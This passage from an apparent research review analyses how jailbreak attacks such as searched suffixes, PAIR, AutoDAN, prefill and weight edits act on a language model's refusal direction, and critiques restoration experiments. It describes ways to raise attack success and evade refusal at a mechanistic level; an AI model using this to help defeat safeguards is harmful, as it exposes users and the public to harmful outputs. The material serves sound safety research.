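| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variance explained by the measured quantities | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Variance explained with the random terms added | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

The coefficient for suffix push is positive in all four models and is the largest of the three coefficients in every model except Vicuna. For a prompt and suffix that are average in every respect, increasing push by one standard deviation raises the fitted chance of success from about 3% to about 39% in Qwen, and from 0.14% to 0.41% in Llama-3.2.

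The negative coefficients for the starting component have a simple possible explanation. The push is the starting component minus the final one, so if success depended only on the final component $f$, the log-odds would be

$$\alpha - \gamma f = \alpha - \gamma c_p + \gamma\,\text{push}_{ps}$$

with a negative coefficient for the start and a positive one for the push. All four models show these signs, though in Llama-3.2 the coefficient for the start isn't distinguishable from zero. Perhaps what counts is where the component ends up, and not how far it falls. This would also explain why the starting component predicts success by itself only in Vicuna, if a good suffix brings high and low prompts down to much the same level.

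Orthogonal shift is a less convincing predictor. On its own, it has a positive coefficient in every model, but when the analysis also includes the push, the coefficient turns negative in Vicuna and Llama-2. This is probably because suffixes that push far also disturb the rest of the activation more, so the positive coefficient reflected the effect of the push. The shift measures only the length of the orthogonal change, not its direction, so some particular orthogonal direction could still matter a great deal.

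In three of the models, the measured quantities explain a high share of the variance for work of this kind. In Llama-3.2 they explain 19%, and the random terms add another 47 percentage points. Particular prompts and suffixes matter a lot in that model, in ways that neither the push nor the shift accounts for.

The push in this study is measured against a prompt with no suffix, so it includes any effect that added text would have. A plot of the cosine with the refusal direction at every layer provides a rough control. In each model, the three most successful suffixes lowered the cosine far more than the three least successful, which lowered it only slightly. Choosing extreme suffixes exaggerates the usual difference, but an effect of length alone would have appeared in both groups.

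The pattern partly carries over between models. When the researchers tried Llama-3.2's suffixes on Qwen, how far the suffixes pushed Qwen's activations again predicted success, with a coefficient of 1.34. When they tried Qwen's suffixes on Llama-3.2, too few attacks succeeded for any coefficient to be statistically significant.

### Rewarding a search for the push

A regression can't show that a larger push makes a suffix succeed, so the researchers also tried to produce larger pushes by adding a term for the push to the usual output loss. They reran the search on Llama-3.2 with 20 prompts and six weights for the new term. Each weight gave 2,000 suffixes, which they tested on all 20 prompts. With the ordinary loss, 1.38% of the 40,000 suffix-prompt pairs succeeded. Four of the six weights beat this baseline, with the best reaching 2.14%, and the other two had success rates of 0.93% and 1.01%.

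The researchers take this as support for their statistical analysis. A relative gain of 55% would be useful to an attacker, but it is weaker evidence for the mechanism than it looks, partly because the 2.14% is the best of six results measured on the same prompts. Also, 2,000 of the 40,000 pairs combined a suffix with the prompt it was built for, and the main analysis had excluded such pairs. The best weight produced 303 more successes than the baseline, so those pairs could in principle account for the entire gain.

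The larger problem is that the paper reports only success rates for the new suffixes, not their push on any prompts. The added term may have raised the success rate by increasing the push, or it may have led the search to different suffixes that happened to work better for another reason. The two weights that did worse are equally hard to interpret. They could have produced suffixes with a large push that failed anyway, which would count against the hypothesis, or the search could have failed to increase the push. Running the model on the finished suffixes and measuring the refusal component would distinguish these cases.

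A parallel test rewarded the orthogonal shift, with only 2,000 pairs per weight. Successes rose from 29 to 53 at the best weight and fell to 2 at the worst. In a third test, the researchers had Vicuna rephrase each request ten ways and checked whether versions with a lower starting component were easier to attack. These versions were easier to attack, but the correlations were only −0.08 in Qwen and −0.18 in Llama-3.2, or about 1% and 3% of the variance.

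### Attacks that rewrite the request

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested six attacks on a sample of 200 harmful prompts, including some that change the request itself, which suffix search does not. They ran Zou and colleagues' suffix search, AutoDAN, which evolves fluent text to place before the request, and PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request over several rounds. They also tested jailbreak templates collected from the internet, rewrites that use persuasion techniques, and a method that scrambles the request's wording and asks the model to recover it. All six attacks lowered the average cosine between the activations and the difference in means, by up to 83%.

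The agreement between such different attacks is striking, but this comparison lacks most of the controls in the suffix study. Coalson and Hong averaged the cosine over layers, including layers where nobody has shown that the direction represents refusal. They compared the attacks with the plain request rather than with harmless text of the same length, although some of these attacks add several paragraphs. They also note that PAIR often builds fictional scenarios whose answers drift from the original request. If the rewritten request is milder, a well-functioning model should show a lower refusal component.

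In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) report results that don't fit the six-attack comparison neatly. They measured successful attacks on Llama-3.1 8B along separate harmfulness and refusal directions at layer 27, reading harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal in the template tokens after it.

| Prompt | Harmfulness | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Active | Active |
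| DAN (the model plays an unrestricted persona) | Active | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Suppressed | Active |
| CodeAttack (the request sits inside a piece of code) | Suppressed | Suppressed |

PAIR lowers the refusal reading in one study and leaves it active in the other. The choice of layer may explain this difference. In Llama-3.1 8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are most alike around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular at layer 27. A prompt that looks harmless will therefore score low on both directions in the middle layers, so an average over all layers could fall even if the refusal reading at layer 27 stays high. Layer 27 is also late enough that Arditi and colleagues would have ruled it out as a source for the direction, though Chua and colleagues report similar patterns at neighbouring layers where the two directions separate. Computing both measures on the same set of PAIR prompts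 would show whether the studies really disagree.

Even by Chua and colleagues' measurements, two of the three attacks suppress refusal. They left out suffixes found by search because Arditi and colleagues had already covered them. Their results also show that a low refusal reading can accompany quite different harm readings. The DAN prompts still registered as harmful, while the CodeAttack prompts didn't. An experimenter who measured only refusal would have missed this difference.

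### When the direction falls and the model still refuses

Coalson and Hong built a model designed to keep refusing when any one direction is removed. They found a refusal direction, removed it while training the model to refuse anyway, and then found the next one. They did this for ten rounds, each time removing all the directions found so far. In the retrained Llama-3 8B, five of the ten directions responded clearly to harmful prompts, with cosines of 0.07 to 0.08, compared with at most 0.03 for ordinary prompts.

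The suffix search reduced each of these five by 10 to 15%. AutoDAN and PAIR reduced the first two by 53 to 58%, to roughly the level of ordinary prompts, but the other three by only 25 to 45%. None of these attacks succeeded on more than 1.5% of requests, and AutoDAN never succeeded. Coalson and Hong conclude that the attacks fail because some refusal directions always stay active.

The uneven fall is well documented, but the activity left in the third, fourth and fifth directions may not be why the attacks fail. When Coalson and Hong ablated all ten directions together, attack success rose only from 0% to 1%, so the retrained model can evidently refuse without any of them. They suspect that the later rounds taught the model to refuse in ways that a linear direction doesn't capture. Whichever explanation is right, a large fall along the first direction gives almost no indication of whether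 this model will comply. Under AutoDAN, the component along that direction fell by more than half, yet no attacks succeeded.

### When refusal stops and the direction stays put

At least one attack reduces refusal without substantially lowering the refusal component. Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *PRISONBREAK*, studied an attack that alters a model's stored weights and leaves the prompt unchanged. In Vicuna 13B, the altered model refused much less often, yet the cosine between its activations and the refusal direction stayed close to the original model's and well above the values under a suffix attack. They suggest that the changed weights may strengthen activity associated with answering, which would then outweigh a refusal signal the model still computes. They report the cosine result for only one model, but that is enough to show that reducing refusal doesn't always require lowering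 the component.

If an attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, those words come after the template tokens and can't affect them, so the refusal component at those tokens is unchanged. Coalson and Hong's retrained Llama-3 8B, which resisted nearly every other attack, gave harmful answers to between 83.5% and 87.5% of requests when they supplied the start of an affirmative reply.

Chua and colleagues describe something similar during generation. They estimated new harmfulness and refusal directions from the reply itself and found that both were strongly active while the model was producing harmful answers to DAN and PAIR prompts. They argue that the refusal signal comes too late to change the reply. The size of the effect is uncertain because they measured each kind of attack at the token where its signal peaked, which makes the signal look strong.

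The harmfulness component can also stay the same while the refusal component falls, as in the earlier work on suffixes that Arditi and colleagues cited and in the DAN result. A claim about a shared mechanism can therefore hold up only if it is about refusal rather than a failure to detect harm.

A different mismatch arises with sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to re-express an activation as a combination of a few features from a large labelled set. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) searched for small input changes that would alter which concepts the autoencoder reported. In most of their scenarios, they succeeded without notably affecting the language model's own activations.

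A refusal component is safer in this one respect. If an attack changes an activation by $\Delta$, the component changes by

$$\left|\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf{T}}\Delta\right| \le \lVert\Delta\rVert$$

so it can't move far unless the activation does. A sparse autoencoder has thresholds, and a tiny change can carry a feature from just below its threshold to just above. An attack objective built on such features could therefore fall steeply while the model goes on computing much what it computed before.

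### What suffixes do to attention

Arditi and colleagues saw attention move from the request to the suffix in one small model. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* examines this shift in far more detail, mostly in Gemma 2 2B. The researchers used the standard output objective to build 1,200 suffixes, each on a single request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60%.

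To find where a suffix acts, the researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked particular routes by which attention carries information out of the suffix. Blocking the route from the suffix to the template tokens made nearly all the attacks fail, while blocking the other routes only occasionally did. Forcing the reply to begin with "Sure" didn't make the attacks succeed again, so the loss of an agreeable first word doesn't fully explain the failures. Even when the researchers supplied a full affirmative opening, blocking the route still defeated more than 60% of attacks for most suffixes.

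The reverse experiment used 300 pairs of one failed and one successful attack on the same request. Copying the attention output at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed. Together, the two experiments are strong evidence about where a suffix has its effect. They don't identify the feature involved, because both interventions change the whole attention output at those tokens, and the refusal component is only a small part of that output.

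The paper's measure of how much a suffix takes over has the same limit. Let $\mathbf{y}$ be the total attention output at the last template token in some layer, and $\mathbf{y}_T$ the part of it that comes from a set of tokens $T$. The dominance of $T$ is

$$D_T = \frac{\mathbf{y}_T^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{y}}{\lVert\mathbf{y}\rVert^2}$$

The values for all the tokens add up to 1. In some layers the adversarial suffix accounted for almost all of the total, and the request's contribution shrank from the early layers on. But the formula doesn't measure refusal, so a suffix could dominate the output and still raise the refusal component.

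An adversarial suffix probably lowers the refusal component by drawing attention away from the request. The attention weights in each head sum to 1, so any weight on the suffix reduces the weight on other tokens. Suppose a head normally gives the request a weight of 0.8, and the request's tokens would add 5 units along the refusal direction at full weight. The head then contributes 4. If a suffix reduces the weight on the request to 0.1, the contribution falls to 0.5, even if the suffix tokens have no component along the refusal direction. This fits what Arditi and colleagues found in Qwen 1.8B. One could check the explanation in Gemma by projecting $\mathbf{y}_T$ onto the refusal direction for the request and for the suffix.

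The takeover seems specific to searched suffixes. The researchers tested six kinds of added text on 30 harmful requests. These included random strings, formatting instructions and a handwritten jailbreak that requires the model to start its answer affirmatively. The searched suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of any other kind. The handwritten jailbreak evidently works without displacing the request as much.

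### A low reading without an attack

The refusal component can also fall when nobody is attacking the model. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They asked each question twice, once as an open question and once with the options and an instruction to reply with only a letter. The models refused many of the open questions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones, and they chose the right letter about as often on questions they had refused in open form as on the rest.

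In Llama-3.1 8B, the open questions that the model refused most of the time had a cosine of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction at layer 11. The same questions in multiple-choice form had a cosine of about 0.035 to 0.038, close to the 0.03 of harmless questions. In Qwen3 8B, the multiple-choice form also had the lower cosine, but both values were near zero and the groups contained only 40 and 27 refused questions, so Epifantsev and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive.

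Two further experiments examined the cause. The first split the multiple-choice prompt into parts and found that the instruction to answer with a single letter accounted for most of the effect. Adding it cut the probability that Llama's reply begins with its usual refusal word, "I", from about 0.5 to 0.05. Telling the model that it was answering a multiple-choice question had much less effect. This experiment measured the output, not the cosine, and an instruction to reply with one letter would make "I" an unlikely first word even if the cosine stayed the same.

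In the second experiment, Epifantsev and colleagues switched off the ten attention heads that contribute most to the answer letter. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of the refusal word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers changed little. They take this as causal evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusing, at least in Llama, since refusal did not return in Qwen. But the heads are in layers 24 to 31, and the low cosine is at layer 11. Later layers can't influence earlier ones at the same token, so competition from these heads can't have lowered the cosine. The format must lower it in some other way, perhaps partly by making the prompt longer.

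### How far a shared mechanism extends

The best-supported finding is that successful searched suffixes lower the refusal component at the template tokens in five small or medium-sized models. In four of these models, across hundreds of thousands of prompt-suffix pairs, attacks are more likely to succeed the more they lower the component. This relationship exists but is weak in Llama-3.2 1B, so it shouldn't be assumed for a new model. There is also good evidence that these suffixes act through attention from the template tokens.

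Persona prompts, persuasion, obfuscation and other rewritten requests commonly lower the average reading of the refusal component, though the result for PAIR is disputed. Many attacks therefore have this effect in common, but they may not share a mechanism. Researchers usually read the component just before the first word of the reply, along a direction selected for its effect on that word, so almost anything that makes a model less likely to begin with a refusal could lower the reading. Examples include a suffix that draws attention away, a story that disguises the request and an exam instruction. The fall could be the step that makes these attacks work, or it could be a result of an earlier step that does.

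The claim that every attack lowers the refusal component is false. Changing the model's weights and supplying the opening of its response both stop it from refusing while leaving the component at or near its usual value. Yu and colleagues could reasonably restrict their proposal to attacks that work through the prompt, and most of the evidence would then support it. An activation objective needs more evidence, because it works only if a suffix that forces the component down also makes the model comply. Only one of these studies rewarded its search for lowering the component, and it did not measure how far the component fell.

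## Testing whether the change caused the behaviour

The fall in the refusal component may make the model answer, or it may be a side effect of something else that does. Measuring the component on more prompts can't settle which, because both explanations predict the same readings. The experimenter has to change the component directly, keep the rest of the attack the same, and see whether the answers change.

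### Restoration and transplant

The restoration test asks whether the fall was needed. The experimenter runs the attacked prompt and, at a template token, sets the refusal component back to its value on the same prompt without the suffix. If $\mathbf{x}_{\text{clean}}$ and $\mathbf{x}_{\text{att}}$ are the activations at that token without and with the attack, the model continues from

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{restored}} = \mathbf{x}_{\text{att}} + \left(c(\mathbf{x}_{\text{clean}}) - c(\mathbf{x}_{\text{att}})\right)\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

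The transplant test asks whether the fall was enough. The experimenter runs the clean prompt and gives it only the attack's refusal component:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{transplanted}} = \mathbf{x}_{\text{clean}} + \left(c(\mathbf{x}_{\text{att}}) - c(\mathbf{x}_{\text{clean}})\right)\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

If the refusal direction is the first axis and the suffix changes an activation from $(3, 4)$ to $(1, 7)$, restoration gives $(3, 7)$ and the transplant gives $(1, 4)$.

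Both tests come from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for splitting the effect of a treatment into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that doesn't. Activation patching is the general name for copying activations from one run of a model into another, and *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces it back to mediation analysis. Experimenters can set the intermediate variable directly in a language model. Researchers in medicine rarely can, so they have to assume that nothing else influences both that variable and the outcome.

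Let $Y(a, m)$ be the share of harmful prompts that the model answers, where $a$ is 1 if the suffix is present and $m$ is 1 if the refusal component has its attacked value. The total effect of the attack is $Y(1,1) - Y(0,0)$, and the two tests give these shares of it:

$$\text{removed by restoration} = \frac{Y(1,1) - Y(1,0)}{Y(1,1) - Y(0,0)}, \qquad \text{reproduced by transplant} = \frac{Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)}{Y(1,1) - Y(0,0)}$$

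*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) copies a whole layer's activation from a harmless prompt into a harmful one and uses a ratio of the same form. The outcome in this ratio is the difference in score between the most likely refusal token and the most likely compliance token. This difference can show effects too small to change an answer, but it covers only one token of the reply.

Ordinary ablation and addition are weaker evidence about an attack, because they set the component to values the attack may never produce. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses both to test whether a direction is relevant "rather than to establish causal mediation".

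Restoration should use each prompt's own clean value, not an average over prompts. Suppose two prompts have clean components of 4 and 12, and the attack lowers them to 2 and 9. Setting both to the average of 8 would raise the first to twice its clean value and push the second even lower than the attack did. The average is also misleading when the attack doesn't change the component. If a prompt stays at 4 under attack, restoring its own value correctly changes nothing. Setting it to the average raises the refusal component by 4, and if the model then refuses, the experimenter will wrongly conclude that the attack had worked by lowering the component.

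An experimenter can restore clean values only at tokens that appear in both runs. The request's activations are already the same in both, so only the template tokens have anything to restore. The suffix tokens don't appear in the clean run, and neither do the words of a harmful answer, because the clean run produced a refusal. Holding the component high at those positions as well adds a push towards refusal that the model never had.

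The main control is a random restoration, which moves the attacked activation as far as the real restoration does, but in a random direction. This control is needed because some attacks are so fragile that any disturbance of that size may break them. The experimenter should also run the restoration code on clean prompts, where it should change nothing, and on harmless prompts with the suffix, which the model should still answer.

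### A worked example

An experimenter has 100 held-out harmful prompts and a suffix that lowers the refusal component on them. The share of prompts the model answers is as follows:

| Condition | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 2% |
| Attacked prompt | 60% |
| Attacked prompt, refusal component restored | 20% |
| Attacked prompt, random restoration of the same size | 50% |
| Clean prompt, only the refusal component transplanted | 25% |

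The attack's total effect is 58 percentage points. Restoration removes 40 points, or 69% of the total. The random restoration removes 10 points, so 30 points, or 52%, depend on the refusal direction. The transplant reproduces 23 points, or 40%.

The shares of 69% and 40% add up to more than 100% because the two tests measure overlapping effects. Restoration measures what the fall in the component contributes when the rest of the attack is present, and the transplant measures what the fall contributes alone. With the component restored, the rest of the attack still adds 18 points. The fall alone adds 23. If the two acted independently, they would add 41 points together, but the full attack adds 58, so the remaining 17 come from their interaction. Restoration removes both the 23 points and the 17, while the transplant can reproduce only the 23.

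The same total effect can give very different pairs of shares:

| How the attack works | Rest of the attack alone | Refusal component alone | Restoration removes | Transplant reproduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either change is enough | 60% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| The two effects add up | 31% | 31% | 50% | 50% |
| Both changes are needed | 2% | 2% | 100% | 0% |
| The example above | 20% | 25% | 69% | 40% |

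The first row shows why restoration alone can mislead. Restoring the component has no effect there, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter, even though lowering it would have been enough to break the model without any suffix. In the third row, someone who ran only the transplant would dismiss a component that the attack depends on.

The transplant's 40% has no control yet. A random change of the same size to the clean prompts might also produce some answers. Until someone tests that, the 40% should be compared with restoration's uncorrected 69%, not the corrected 52%.

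As for precision, the same prompts appear in every condition, so the experimenter can count those that differ. Suppose 33 prompts get an answer only under the random restoration and 3 only under the real one. The difference is 30 points with a standard error of

$$\frac{\sqrt{33 + 3 - 30^2/100}}{100} \approx 0.052$$

which gives an interval of about 20 to 40 points, or 34% to 69% of the total effect if we treat the total as exact. One hundred prompts are enough to show that the refusal direction matters here, but not to say whether it accounts for a third of the effect or two thirds.

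There is also a close relation between the two edits. The restored activation can be written as the clean activation plus the orthogonal part of the attack's change:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{restored}} = \mathbf{x}_{\text{clean}} + \left(I - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf{T}}\right)\left(\mathbf{x}_{\text{att}} - \mathbf{x}_{\text{clean}}\right)$$

Transplanting the orthogonal part into a clean run gives the edited token exactly the same activation as in the restoration test. The two runs differ only at other positions, mainly because the restored run still contains the suffix, which later layers and later tokens can attend to. If the restored run gives many more answers than the transplant run, the suffix is also affecting the output through those other positions.

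### Yu and colleagues' restoration experiment

The claim that attacks in general work by removing the refusal feature rests largely on an experiment from September 2024. Yu and colleagues took 400 requests from HarmBench and attacked Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B with four attacks: Zou and colleagues' suffix search, PAIR, AutoDAN and a fixed set of human-written jailbreak prompts. For each attack and model, they kept the requests for which the HarmBench classifier judged the attack successful.

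They first checked whether the attacks shifted activations opposite to the refusal direction. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation of the original requests from that of the attacked versions, then took the cosine between this shift and the reversed refusal direction. For comparison, they used a meaningless direction, the difference between two random halves of their harmful and harmless prompts. On average across layers, the shifts from all four attacks lined up much better with the reversed refusal direction than with the meaningless one.

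Yu and colleagues then reran the successful attacks, resetting the refusal component at each layer to its average on the original harmful requests. Every attack succeeded much less often, and they concluded that removing the refusal feature is a general mechanism of jailbreaks.

This is causal evidence, and it covers attacks that look very different from one another. But the design allows another explanation. Arditi and colleagues had found that raising the refusal component makes models refuse even harmless requests they would otherwise answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) finds the same for prompts that models normally accept, with a large effect in Llama, a moderate one in Qwen and a smaller one in Gemma. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that steering every prompt towards refusal works well on harmful prompts but noticeably degrades performance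 on benign ones. A large enough push towards refusal could therefore defeat an attack that had worked in a different way.

Restoring each prompt's own value would have limited the push to whatever the attack had taken away. Yu and colleagues restored the population average, and their selection of prompts makes this more of a problem. In a later evaluation in the same paper, on 400 requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, the unmodified models often gave harmful answers with no attack at all:

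| Model | No attack | Suffix search | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 10.4% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 41.1% | 63.5% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 72.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 28.7% | 61.4% | 38.4% | 13.0% | 26.2% |

If the rates were similar in the restoration experiment, many of Mistral's "successful attacks" were on requests that Mistral answers even without an attack. Those requests have no lost refusal to restore, and raising their component to the average for all harmful requests would push it above its clean value. In Llama-3 and Gemma, two of the four attacks did worse than no attack. AutoDAN's 2.1% success rate in Llama-3 would leave only about eight successes out of 400, a very small sample for estimating an average shift.

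Because the test included only attacks that had succeeded, an intervention that merely scrambles some of the answers can only lower the success rate. A random restoration would have shown how much of the drop came from such scrambling, but Yu and colleagues did not report one. They did compare the refusal direction with 99 random directions, but to find which disturbance most weakens a model's preference for refusing. Refusal directions from the last few layers came close to the most damaging of the 100. The test also left out failed attacks. If those lowered the component just as much as successful attacks did, the fall would not be enough to explain success.

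Yu and colleagues checked whether restoration damages the model by measuring scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation. The scores barely moved. Llama-3 went from 65.9 to 65.5 on MMLU and from 7.24 to 7.07 on MT-Bench. These results may be more informative than Yu and colleagues recognise. According to the text, the scores came from models whose refusal component was held at the level of harmful requests. If so, holding it there did not make the models refuse ordinary questions, which supports the causal claim by making a general push towards refusal a much weaker objection. But the table labels its rows with the paper's abbreviation for ablation, and removing the refusal component should also change scores on harmless questions very little. If the scores came from ablation, they do not support the causal claim.

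Yu and colleagues built a defence on this idea, and its results are indirect evidence. They trained models to refuse harmful requests while the refusal feature was ablated in half of the training passes, so that refusal would depend on it less. This lowered the success rate of suffix search from 27.1% to 13.3% on Llama-3 and from 61.4% to 11.6% on Gemma, as we would expect if the attacks worked by removing the feature. However, a defence that trains against general disturbances of the input, without using the refusal direction, lowered the rates to 11.8% and 14.9% respectively. So the improvement doesn't establish that the attacks work by removing the refusal feature.

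A smaller study, *Question, Then Affirm* (2026), includes the missing control, a random shift of the same size. It tests prompts that question a statement and then reaffirm it, which leaves models less inclined to refuse than if the prompt had simply made the statement. A shift along the refusal direction restored refusal in 11 of 13 selected cases, while the random shift restored it in 1. A fixed shift that restored refusal for 11 of 13 reaffirmed prompts restored it for none of the versions that only questioned the statement, whose refusal component started lower. This suggests a threshold, which is another reason to restore the component to its original value instead of adding a fixed amount. Thirteen selected cases are too few to show how common the effect is.

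### Restoring refusal when the attack never touches the prompt

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, July 2026) shows how much a control can change a result. It studies prefill, an attack in which the attacker writes the first few words of the model's reply. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, an agreeable opening cut the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 100% to 3%.

Under prefill, a classifier reading the last token of the prompt still gave the harmful requests that the model answered an average score of 0.975, compared with 0.055 for benign requests. The attack could not have changed this score, because the attacker's words come after the prompt and can't affect the activations there. Kwon therefore attributes the unchanged score to the architecture and doesn't count it as an experimental finding. For the same reason, $c(\mathbf{x}_{\text{clean}})$ and $c(\mathbf{x}_{\text{att}})$ are equal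 at the template tokens, so the restoration test has no difference to restore there, and any change that prefill makes to the signal must be in the reply.

The reply is a difficult place to run the test because it contains different words in the two runs. Kwon measured the harm signal at the start of the reply, and the reading mostly reflected which words were there. It was 2.80 without the attack and 0.22 with it, but it fell even further, to −0.82, when the forced opening was an innocuous phrase about a fun fact. The drop under attack therefore doesn't show that the attack suppressed a feature. Since there is no clean value to properly restore, Kwon's experiments add signals to the reply instead.

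In the first test, Kwon replaced the whole activation at the start of the reply with the average activation from either harmful or benign prompts. With both replacements, refusals returned to 100% at three of the four layers tested and to 97% at the other. Replacing the activation had simply disrupted the forced opening, after which the model went back to refusing. Without the benign control, the harmful-prompt result would have seemed like decisive evidence that the attack works by displacing the harm signal.

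Adding only the harm direction gave a smaller effect that survived its control:

| Test, at layer 12 | Harm direction | Random direction | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 100 requests | 48% | 14% | 34 points (22 to 46) |
| 100 held-out requests | 42% | 13% | 29 points (16 to 41) |

The figures are the share of harmful requests the model refused under attack. For the held-out test, Kwon estimated the direction from 200 other requests, so overlap between the prompts can't explain the effect. With the harm direction, refusals of benign requests rose only to 12%.

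The random directions' results varied widely around their averages. In the first test Kwon used 24 random directions, and their results ranged from 0% to 60%, so at least one restored more refusals than the harm direction, which restored 48%. At layer 8 the harm direction restored 33% against a random average of 16%, but four random directions did better than 33%. The harm direction clearly beats the average random direction, but at layer 8 it would not stand out among 25 directions. An experimenter who tried only one or two random directions could have found almost any result.

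The result also depends on the strength of the intervention. At half strength, adding the harm direction restored no refusals. At one and a half times the strength it restored 74%, but refusals of benign requests rose to 28%, and at double strength the model's text became incoherent. Because the 48% depends so heavily on the strength chosen, it is not an estimate of how much of the attack works by suppressing the harm signal. The result also depends on which tokens are edited. Adding the direction at every token, including those of the prompt, raised refusals of benign requests from 12% to 40% but refusals of harmful ones only from 48% to 58%. Restricting the edit to the tokens that the attack affects reduces this danger, which was also present in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

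Kwon's strongest intervention shifted the reply's activations over the first half of the generated words by the average difference between an ordinary refusal and an attacked reply. On held-out requests, this restored 74% of refusals, while a random shift of the same size restored none. Refusals of benign requests rose only from 12% to 18%. The intervention worked nearly as well in Phi-3-mini. The result is robust, but it is harder to interpret than the single-direction result because Kwon recorded the ordinary activations while the model was writing a refusal. The difference may therefore include everything involved in writing one, including word choice, and adding it could make the model write a refusal even if the attack had worked some other way.

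Kwon tested more directly how prefill works by stopping the early part of the reply from attending to the attacker's opening. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, but were at 1% when the same amount of attention was removed from other tokens. In the base version of the model, which has had no safety training, the same intervention reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the matched control left it at 64%. Much of prefill's effect therefore seems to come from a language model's ordinary tendency to continue the text it is given. Kwon found only a small additional effect that depended on safety training. The models were small, and Kwon counted refusals using a list of phrases, though a separate check of harmful content gave consistent results.

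### Stopping an answer without producing a refusal

Researchers usually report that compliance fell in a restoration test, but not what the model did instead. In August 2026, Liu and colleagues showed that the difference can be large. They gave models two versions of questions with options A and B, one with an instruction to answer and the other with an instruction to withhold the answer. The paired runs matched closely enough to copy activations in both directions.

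In Qwen2.5 7B, copying the activation at the last token from the answering run into the withholding run always made the model give the right answer, but copying it in the other direction never restored refusal. When Liu and colleagues copied the activations at the last three tokens in that direction at layer 16, answers fell to zero and explicit refusals rose to 84%. When the instruction was instead to give the wrong option, copying the activation at a single token worked in both directions, so the asymmetry isn't just a feature of overriding an instruction.

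They then averaged the differences between the paired runs to get a single direction. This direction accounted for 84% to 89% of the difference, depending on the layer, which made it a strong candidate for controlling whether the model answered or refused. Adding it to the answering run at half strength stopped every answer, but explicit refusals reached 84% only at four times that strength. At strengths in between, the model often neither answered nor refused. In the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5, adding or removing the direction had very little effect, although it captured the difference between the runs about as well.

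Most of these experiments concern an instruction to withhold an answer, which may work differently from a model's trained refusal of harmful requests, but Liu and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they copied whole activations on a selected set of harmful prompts. Because of this asymmetry, an experimenter running the restoration test should count answers, coherent refusals and all other outputs separately. In the worked example, restoration left 80 of the 100 prompts unanswered, but the 20% compliance rate doesn't show how many of those 80 were refusals. If 75 were ordinary refusals, restoration brought back the model's normal behaviour. If only 30 were, and the other 50 were fragments or changes of subject, restoration mostly disrupted the answers the attack would have produced.

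Removal has a different limitation because it can only have an effect where there is a component left to remove. In *Furina*, Wu, Zhang and Gao (2026) measured the largest refusal component at any layer of Llama-2 7B for harmful requests and for rewritten versions of them. It fell from 0.68 for the original requests to 0.08 for the most heavily rewritten ones, while the share of requests that got at least one unsafe answer in eight attempts rose from 1% to 42%. Ablating the direction on the rewritten requests would remove very little, whether or not the fall had caused the unsafe answers. A transplant test can also miss an effect. If an attack lowers the component only partly, transplanting that fall may change the answer only for prompts that the model was already close to answering.

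### When an intervention has its effect by another route

Even a well-controlled restoration can give the right behaviour for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that changing an activation along a chosen direction can make a model act as if a feature had changed, when the effect comes from a "dormant parallel pathway", a part of the activation that did not vary between the original runs and affects the output only because the intervention moved it.

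The earlier example with refusal and formality shows how this could happen to a restoration test. The estimated direction $(0.8, 0.6)$ mixed the refusal signal (the first number) with formality (the second), and the suffix changed the activation from $(4, 3)$ to $(3.9, -5.2)$, lowering the reading from 5 to 0 almost entirely through formality. Suppose that this suffix does make the model answer, through some other part of the activation. Restoration then adds 5 units along the estimated direction:

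$$(3.9, -5.2) + 5 \times (0.8, 0.6) = (7.9, -2.2)$$

The reading is back at its clean value of 5. But the true refusal signal, which the attack had barely changed, has almost doubled, and the model may well refuse for that reason. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that the attack had worked by lowering refusal. A random restoration would not reveal the mistake, because a random direction would hardly affect the refusal signal. The independent direction from the earlier example would reveal it. The reading along that direction was 4 without the suffix and 3.9 with it, so there was nothing to restore, but it is 7.9 after the restoration.

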